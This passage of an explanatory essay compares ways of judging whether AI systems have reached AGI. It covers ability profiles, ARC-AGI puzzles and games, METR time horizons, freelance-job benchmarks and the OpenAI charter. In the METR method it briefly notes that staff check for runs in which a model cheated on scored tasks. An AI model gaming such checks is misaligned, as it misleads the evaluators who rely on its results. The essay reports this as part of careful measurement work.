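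Almost no human could pass the physics test, so Chen and colleagues, in their Nature essay, would say that it tests for something beyond general intelligence. Hassabis can reply that the range of human ability includes what the most capable people have done, so a machine with that whole range should be able to do the same. Legg's minimal AGI is closer to requiring no large gap where an ordinary adult has none. The two improvements also matter more for Legg's minimum, since ordinary tasks often depend on getting facts right and keeping track of documents. More accurate recall would not be enough for the physics test, because nobody had yet written the theory down.

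### Are equal weights arbitrary?

The weights given to the ten abilities are largely a matter of choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They gave each ability 10 points to favour breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. If lasting memory counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. If speed did not count at all, it would rise to 60%. The weights within each ability are just as open to dispute. Fluency of recall, which includes sketching many figures quickly, carries 6 points and avoiding hallucination carries 4, proportions that a hospital or law firm would be unlikely to choose.

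Averaging the scores is a bigger problem than the exact weights, because strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. A model could score 90% with no lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say such a model would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the same ten scores. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, its ordinary average is 50%. Its geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 30%. Its harmonic mean, which gives the lower score still more influence, is 18%. All three are versions of a general formula in which a number, *p*, sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. It is 1 for the ordinary average, 0 for the geometric mean and −1 for the harmonic mean.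 Fourati averages the results over every value of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

On the stricter measures, lasting memory matters far more than hallucination. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. By the same formula, ending its hallucinations would add only about one point, while complete lasting memory would raise the score to about 61%. On the ordinary average, ending hallucinations would add 4 points and complete lasting memory would add 10.

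Fourati's numbers also depend on an arbitrary choice. Any zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. A constant a thousand times larger would double GPT-5's geometric mean. Fourati points out that 24% is close to the score of about 18% that a version of GPT-5 got on a difficult set of reasoning puzzles, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. The argument against averaging is still sound, and DeepMind's profiles avoid the problem by having no total. GPT-5's zero for lasting memory is the same under every scheme, so it is more informative than either 57% or 24%.

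### Do tests built for people suit machines?

Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers, meaning that they may measure something other than the intended ability. Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, is a standard reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when given the same puzzles as text. The low scores came mainly from trouble perceiving the images, so a grader who took them at face value would have underestimated the models' reasoning.

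The IQ scores in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) should be treated with caution. On tests based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the paper gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 121 under one scoring method and 81 under another. But the two methods gave identical results for four of the eight models and nearly identical results for two more. The first method also put GPT-4 at 99 and GPT-5 at 100, although GPT-4's best result on any ability was 0.46 out of 1 and GPT-5's was 0.97. These scores may be better evidence about how the study converted its results to IQ than about whether human tests suit machines.

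Human tests also rely on assumptions about the person taking them. Decades of research link people's test results to their performance at work, but zxsimon notes that little comparable research exists for language models. It is also hard to know whether a model's score reflects its full ability, since the score can change with the wording of the prompt. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work, and that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines.

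The comparison can also be unfair in the other direction. A score of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test represents mastery of all ten areas, which many college graduates lack. A blind professor would lose the 10 points for vision and several more for visual memory, but nobody would doubt the professor's general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. If Hendrycks and colleagues' test made the same allowance, many of the points GPT-5 loses in vision and sound would matter less.

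The lack of lasting memory is harder to excuse in this way. It affects tasks whether they arrive as images or as text, and both frameworks count it as a weakness. People with severe amnesia remain intelligent in many respects, as David Duffy argued about Korsakoff's syndrome. But an ordinary adult knows more about a new job after a month, whereas GPT-5 would have begun each day with the same weights.

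## The case for judging how quickly a system learns something new

Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the points to storing new memories, while the AI researcher François Chollet judges intelligence entirely by learning. In his view, developers can make a system good at almost any fixed task with enough training data, so a high score on the task is weak evidence of intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) defines a generally intelligent system as one that gains new skills efficiently and solves problems it was not designed or trained to solve.

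Chollet's definition conflicts with the Nature essay's reply about the two chess masters. They are equally skilled, but by his definition the one who learned in a year is more intelligent than the one who took ten, provided both started with the same knowledge.

### The 2019 formula

Chollet turned the idea into a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Without some of its detail, the formula is:

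*I* = average over a range of tasks of [*V* × *G* / (*P* + *E*)]

- *V* is the value of reaching a chosen level of skill at the task.
- *G* is the difficulty of generalization, or how far the task goes beyond what the system practised.
- *P* is prior knowledge, which the system had before it began to practise.
- *E* is experience, the relevant new information in the practice data.

Chollet measures *G*, *P* and *E* against the shortest computer program that performs the task. For example, *G* is the fraction of that program that the best solution to the practice examples does not provide.

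Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, with *V* at 1, *G* at 0.6 and *P* at 0.1 for both. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5, so the first scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. If a developer trains a third system on so many near-copies of the task that the best solution to the copies also solves the task itself, *G* falls to zero and so does the score, however well the system performs.

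Nobody can calculate a language model's score with the formula, because it requires the shortest program for each task and no general method can find that for every task. Chollet instead built tests from unfamiliar puzzles that require only what young children know about objects, shapes and counting. This is meant to keep prior knowledge and experience roughly equal for everyone.

In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 made its expensive breakthrough of December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1.

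A private set of puzzles prevents models from memorizing the answers. But Chollet and colleagues think models have still become skilled at the test by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended this. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the test's colour code. That is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles, though they could not tell how much this raised its score.

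They explain the jagged profile in a similar way. They say reasoning models do well where their training covered the subject and a program could check the answers, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. This overstates the difference, since a lawyer also reasons better about leases than about circuits. But their explanation does fit METR's finding that progress has been fastest on work that a program can check.

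### Games without instructions

The third version consists of 135 short computer games, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine rules the player met earlier.

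The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco, and it did not select them for skill at puzzles. Each person got one attempt at a game. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

Finishing is only part of the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* describes intelligence as "the conversion ratio between environment information and agent behavior", so the foundation also counts the player's actions. It divides the human action count for a level by the model's count and squares the result:

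- A model that uses as many actions as the human baseline scores 100% for the level.
- A model that uses twice as many scores 25%.
- A model that uses ten times as many scores 1%.

The squaring lowers the score of a model that tries everything until something works. The foundation stops a run at five times the human median number of actions, where a level would score only 4%. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes four out of five levels can score at most 66.7% for the game. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, however long it takes.

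Descriptions of the human baseline differ because the foundation changed it. The Decoder reported that at launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one player's lucky early choice could then set the baseline for a level. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player on each level, which raised scores by about half a percentage point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls this the "upper median" because, when an even number of people complete a level, the slower of the middle two sets the baseline (the third-fastest of four, for example).

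The human baseline for each level excludes people who failed to complete it. In *momom2's Shortform*, the blogger momom2 objects that this guarantees high human scores. momom2 also calls the claim that people solve 100% of the games while AI solves under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose an analysis that would give a striking result.

The foundation's figures partly support the complaint. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. On two of those games, only two people finished. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every game at the pace of a typical successful player, and an ordinary person would score much less. The gap between people and models in spring 2026 was still real, because models then rarely got beyond the first levels.

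### From under 1% to 81%

The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same instructions and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The best scores on it rose quickly during 2026:

- **April:** Claude Opus 4.6 led the first official table with 0.5%.
- **Around the start of June:** Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.
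- **9 July:** GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.
- **24 July:** Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).
- **2 September:** GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.
- **4 December:** Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

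The earliest scores are not strictly comparable with the rest, because around June the foundation reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. The new wording can hardly explain a rise from 1.5% to 81.2%. Much of the press coverage in September made a worse comparison, between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and the 99.9% that Astra achieved with OpenAI's own software for preserving its reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch report did the same.

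Once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. In one run with OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. These results contradicted one of the foundation's predictions, that models would need many more actions than people even on games they could finish.

Astra was far less efficient with money. Its best run on the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, whereas a human tester cost roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved. Chollet's formula has no term for money or computing power. The foundation lists time and computing power among the resources an intelligent system should use efficiently, but it chose to count only actions.

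The score also doesn't account for what a model learned before the game began. A model that had trained on thousands of similar games would get less credit for the same play under Chollet's formula, but it gets full credit on the leaderboard. The foundation tries to limit this problem by making the private games unlike the public ones and keeping purpose-built harnesses off the official table. In one early experiment, researchers at Duke University built such a harness using three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but stayed at 0% on a different one. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games, and the model had not become better at learning in general.

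### The competition results of December 2026

The foundation also runs an annual competition, ARC Prize, for open-source systems that work offline on limited hardware. It announced the 2026 results on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, according to Faisal, compared with 24.03% for the winner a year earlier. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 prize for a perfect score went unclaimed.

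These entries help show what kind of learning the games require. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran an open Chinese model for nine hours on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 track's public leaderboard. Its agents tested guesses with short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that they could read after the context window filled up and was reset. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games.

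So a model can learn to play an unfamiliar game well with only its context window and a folder of notes. But Frieder designed the system for this competition, and one of the selected entries used weights from additional reinforcement learning. This preparation counts against the system under Chollet's definition.

Some evidence also suggests that good results on the older puzzles don't require a huge store of knowledge. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score of 2025, though the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

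### What the replays show

Because the foundation records every move, researchers can check how a model won or lost. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding tools analyzed the logs first, and a person then checked the findings.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Claude Opus 4.7 knew by the fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by the sixth it had seen another key pour or dip the paint, but it never connected the two.

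The models also mistook new games for ones they knew from training, which hurt their performance. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory.

Winning a level could reinforce a mistaken theory. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level happened to be easy enough to win despite this mistake. On the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, Opus kept a version of the same theory and never recovered.

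When the models failed, Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it. In one game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect and then went on considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The comparison needs some caution because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the foundation used a special mode to obtain it.

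In Astra's replays from September, by contrast, the notes are in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. Others record which point on the grid works which control, or where the player is, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Notes like these let a model work out the result of several moves before making any of them.

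The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in July, before Astra, Opus 5 had translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections. The foundation thought Astra's notes stood out for being precise and compact. The replays can't prove that the notation caused the higher scores, but it gives the model a single account of the rules to use from move to move, which the spring models lacked.

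More accurate recall of facts would have done little to help the models that failed in spring, because the games contain no facts to recall. Longer context could help more. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell a million-token window holds about 240 frames, and a long game can last many more frames than that. But in the paint game, Opus made both of its observations within six moves, and they were still in the window when it failed to combine them.

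### Why the foundation does not call this AGI

ARC Prize warned at launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning when Astra came close to that score. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the designers fixed the rules and goals in advance. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with colleagues who change their minds and with goals that nobody has settled.

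The games are also short, and people who finished one took a median of about eight minutes. A high score therefore shows that a model can learn within a session, but not whether it would know more about a job after a month of doing it. As a further condition, the foundation says a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, where the best score is still 81.2%.

It now wants to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas.

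That gap may already be closing. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". By December, according to Faisal, the ARC Prize team was saying that AI proofs about fluid flow and of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, drew on the same abilities as its games. The team described this as working exhaustively through problems that someone has already stated formally. That distinction is fair, but it is much narrower than the January claim.

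Anyone who thinks current models qualify can complain that the standard keeps rising, because the foundation has released a harder test each time models caught up with the last one. When it published its human results for ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that AGI had not arrived and called the data "the receipt". Within months, Astra was beating the typical successful player and the foundation was asking for something else.

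The foundation answers that Chollet designed the series to track the remaining gap between people and AI, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will be here when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". He stated this rule before the second and third versions came out, so the foundation did not invent it to explain away Astra's success.

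The gap has also been closing faster. The first version lasted about five years. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on the second within 15 months of that version's release. The third lasted about six months, if the runs with OpenAI's software count. Still, it is unclear when Chollet's rule would be met, because someone may think of a suitable task next year even if nobody can this year.

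ARC-AGI-4 could also conflict with the rule in another way, because ordinary people can learn a small game in a few minutes but few produce new ideas on demand. If the new tasks are easy for people, a model's failure on them will show the kind of gap Chollet describes. If most people fail them too, the test will be closer to Hassabis's physics test, and Chen and colleagues could again reply that it requires more than general intelligence.

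## The case for judging the work a system can do unaided

Supporters of the work test ask how many paid jobs a system could do from start to finish without help. They don't care how the system learned or what its profile of mental abilities is. The games in ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, last a few minutes, and their results have no commercial value.

Supporters of this approach argue that a job calls on many abilities at once. A bookkeeper reads invoices, adds up figures, remembers how each client likes things done, and notices when a receipt is missing and asks for it. If one of these abilities is missing, the books are wrong. Judging the finished books avoids the problem with Hendrycks and colleagues' score, because the judge doesn't have to list the abilities or choose weights for them. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar "employment test", one of many proposals that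 AGI Society lists. He claimed that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay.

### What OpenAI's charter requires

The best-known version is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of that definition is open to interpretation.

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to correct it at every step, but it doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. Junior employees also get instructions and have their work reviewed, so someone has to decide whether a model qualifies if it works alone for a day and then needs an hour of corrections.

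"Outperform humans" is a higher bar than matching them, but it could mean beating the average worker or the best one, and on quality, speed or price. For example, a machine translation that is slightly worse than a professional's but costs a hundredth as much outperforms it on price but not on quality.

"Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. Which work counts also depends on the year, because people tend to move to other work once machines do a job cheaply. A system that could do most of the jobs of 2018 might therefore do only a small part of what people are paid for in 2040.

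The charter's definition has no separate requirement for truth or memory, so false statements count against a system only if they spoil the work. A model that sometimes made things up could still qualify if it caught its errors before delivering the work. Waiting for instructions at every step would disqualify a model, even one that never made a false statement.

### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

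For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, allowed OpenAI to withhold its technology from Microsoft once it achieved AGI, which Siegler writes gave OpenAI "a position of power" over its partner. OpenAI's nonprofit board could originally decide on its own that the company had reached AGI.

The charter's wording was too vague for a contract of this size. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial threshold in 2023. OpenAI would have reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. That figure was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive, and it had no connection to any mental ability.

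In late 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft weakened the AGI clause in their contract. OpenAI's board lost its power to declare AGI alone, and Microsoft kept rights to some of the technology even after AGI. On February 27, 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but two months later they dropped the clause (Willison, 2026).

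Fixed dates replaced it. According to The Decoder, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. Those payments are capped and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they no longer stop when OpenAI achieves AGI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September, his remark therefore didn't change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

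### How METR measures a time horizon

The charter comes with no procedure for measuring autonomy. The closest thing to one is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.
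2. A model, running in a harness, attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff check for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's results. The curve gives the probability of success for a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

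The curve is *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 1. The model then has a 50% chance on an 8-hour task, 80% on a 2-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes or less. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

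An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one fault exposes another.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March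 she thought that prediction was far too low.

These figures became less precise as fewer tasks remained that models could not do. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

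For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably with a 50% success rate. It also reports that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates, so "a week" is a rough figure.

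The same update included a few tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The AI tests that models designed were still of no use to METR. However, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

### Horizons on a company's own work

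OpenAI has published figures for the research tasks its own staff give to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates how long each task would take a person and how often agents finish it without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

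The October figures allow a rough curve like METR's. If the typical task is near the middle of its time band, the success rate is 50% for tasks of a little over two hours and 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes. Success rates also vary widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

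These ratios are uncertain. Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, not with METR's own measurements of the same models. Some of the tasks that staff give agents may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate however good the model was. Still, METR's own account of its method gives reason to expect a gap of this kind.

METR times people who are new to the project. The engineer who wrote the code might need two hours for a repair that takes a newcomer eight, so the same model would have a shorter horizon if METR timed the engineer. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and have no such check. When METR had people judge the whole result, including quality that automatic tests miss, the models' success rate dropped substantially.

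### Tests built from paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index, a test that Scale AI created with the Center for AI Safety, covers far more than software. Its 240 real freelance projects span 23 fields, from architecture and animation to data analysis, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI.

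The model receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The model succeeds on a project if a client would find its work at least as good. Its score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which it succeeds. People have no separate score because the professional's work is the standard, though a second freelancer would probably fall short of it on some projects too.

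The best automation rate at launch was 2.5%. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder puts Fable 5 at 16.1%.) The models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would.

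In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models', but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety says a client would have rejected Fable 5's work on both projects.

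An automated judge that the center built missed many such faults. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times the score human evaluators gave it. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and current models are weak at using the software this requires.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate a time horizon from the projects, but the method did not work because models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. Models could finish some artwork or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a professional can do quickly. METR's estimate of a working week therefore applies to software and similar tasks, and is little guide to the length of design or music jobs a model could manage.

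GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, uses shorter assignments from 44 occupations in nine industries, including law, nursing and finance. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by a human expert, without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so two equally good workers would each score at least 50%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored about 71%.

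Despite that result, GPT-5.2 was close to the bottom of the Remote Labor Index, which tests different work. In GDPval, the model gets a well-defined piece of a job, often one that ends in a document, and models are good at documents. In the Remote Labor Index, it has to complete the whole project, and the work includes a lot of drawing, sound and video. A high GDPval score is good evidence that a model can produce professional documents when someone else has decided what is needed, but weaker evidence that it could do the job alone.

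For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported two newer tests, placing Agents' Last Exam under computer use and AutomationBench under professional work. These are the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Model | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | 17.4% |

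Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench. These scores show progress from one model to the next, but not how close any model is to a competent employee, because the announcement includes neither the criteria for passing a task nor human scores for comparison.

### Earnings, adoption and physical work

The $100 billion threshold is easy to attack because a narrow product could meet it. Google's parent company made about that much profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody thinks an advertising system is generally intelligent. A general system could also fall short of the threshold if several companies had equally capable ones and competition pushed prices too low for any of them to make much profit.

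Supporters of the charter can reply that the threshold was a contract term, not part of the charter's definition. A single narrow product cannot do most kinds of work, however much it earns. But the charter uses the word "systems", and thousands of narrow programs might together cover most work. Nilsson had already addressed this in 2005 by calling for a general system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. This condition brings the work test closer to Chollet's, because the system has to learn each job.

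Whether a system is adopted depends on more than what it can do. A hospital may leave a capable system unused because the law forbids it, patients distrust it or nobody has connected it to the records. Morris and colleagues made this point in 2023, and added that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value. Counting the jobs that AI has already taken over would therefore understate what it can do.

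Defenders answer that "outperform" refers to ability, which tests can measure before anyone adopts the system. The Remote Labor Index measures it without needing a client to buy the model's work. But real use reveals weaknesses that tests miss, as OpenAI's figures for its own research show, so low adoption may reflect those weaknesses rather than slow customers.

The hardest objection to answer is that much paid work is physical. A language model cannot lay bricks or lift a patient. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs, which paid 46% of wages, entirely from home. A system that outperformed people in all of those jobs would still fall short of "most" work, whether measured by jobs or by wages.

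Defenders usually respond by limiting the definition to mental work or to what a person can do at a computer. This is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but it changes what the charter says and departs from Gubrud's original idea of AGI, which included running a mine. They could instead count tasks rather than whole jobs, since nurses and builders also do paperwork, or wait for models that can control robots well.

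### Whether any current model meets the charter definition

On this evidence, no current model qualifies, even if physical work is left out. On the Remote Labor Index, the broadest test of complete remote jobs, Fable 5 matched the professional on fewer than one project in six. A newer model would have to score more than three times as high to pass half. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may well have narrowed the gap, since the best score nearly doubled between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. However, neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in Hong's tests.

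Models also lack full autonomy in AI research, where they are unusually strong. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Three days after Brockman's remark about the AGI era, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern". The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

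Better factual knowledge and longer context would help with work that depends on records and documents, but they would not have fixed the ring's prongs or the misshapen bathroom. The case for current models is strongest on software tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Models finish work of this kind that takes a skilled newcomer days, and they are usually faster, but such tasks are a small part of paid work.

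## Doubts about the machine and doubts about the question

Each of the four tests sets a standard that a language model might meet by improving. Some critics think no amount of improvement would be enough, because language models are the wrong kind of system. Others don't object to language models in particular but think there is no standard to meet. Both views lead people to dismiss announcements of AGI, but the first is a prediction about technology and the second is an objection to the concept of general intelligence, so someone could easily hold one without the other.

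### LeCun's case for learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 and pioneered the neural networks that phone cameras now use, was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. He left to start AMI, which raised a reported $1 billion, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI builds world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to their own actions.

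One of LeCun's arguments is a piece of arithmetic, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports from a recent interview:

1. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, almost all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.
3. The optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain, which makes about 115 terabytes over those hours.

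A small child has seen about as much data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but it counts bytes, not useful information. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, so much of the 115 terabytes is repetition. Text is a condensed record of what people thought worth writing down. A child who is blind from birth gets none of this visual data but can still grow up with normal intelligence, with help from touch and hearing. Leading models also train on images, so a conclusion about text alone does not strictly apply to them.

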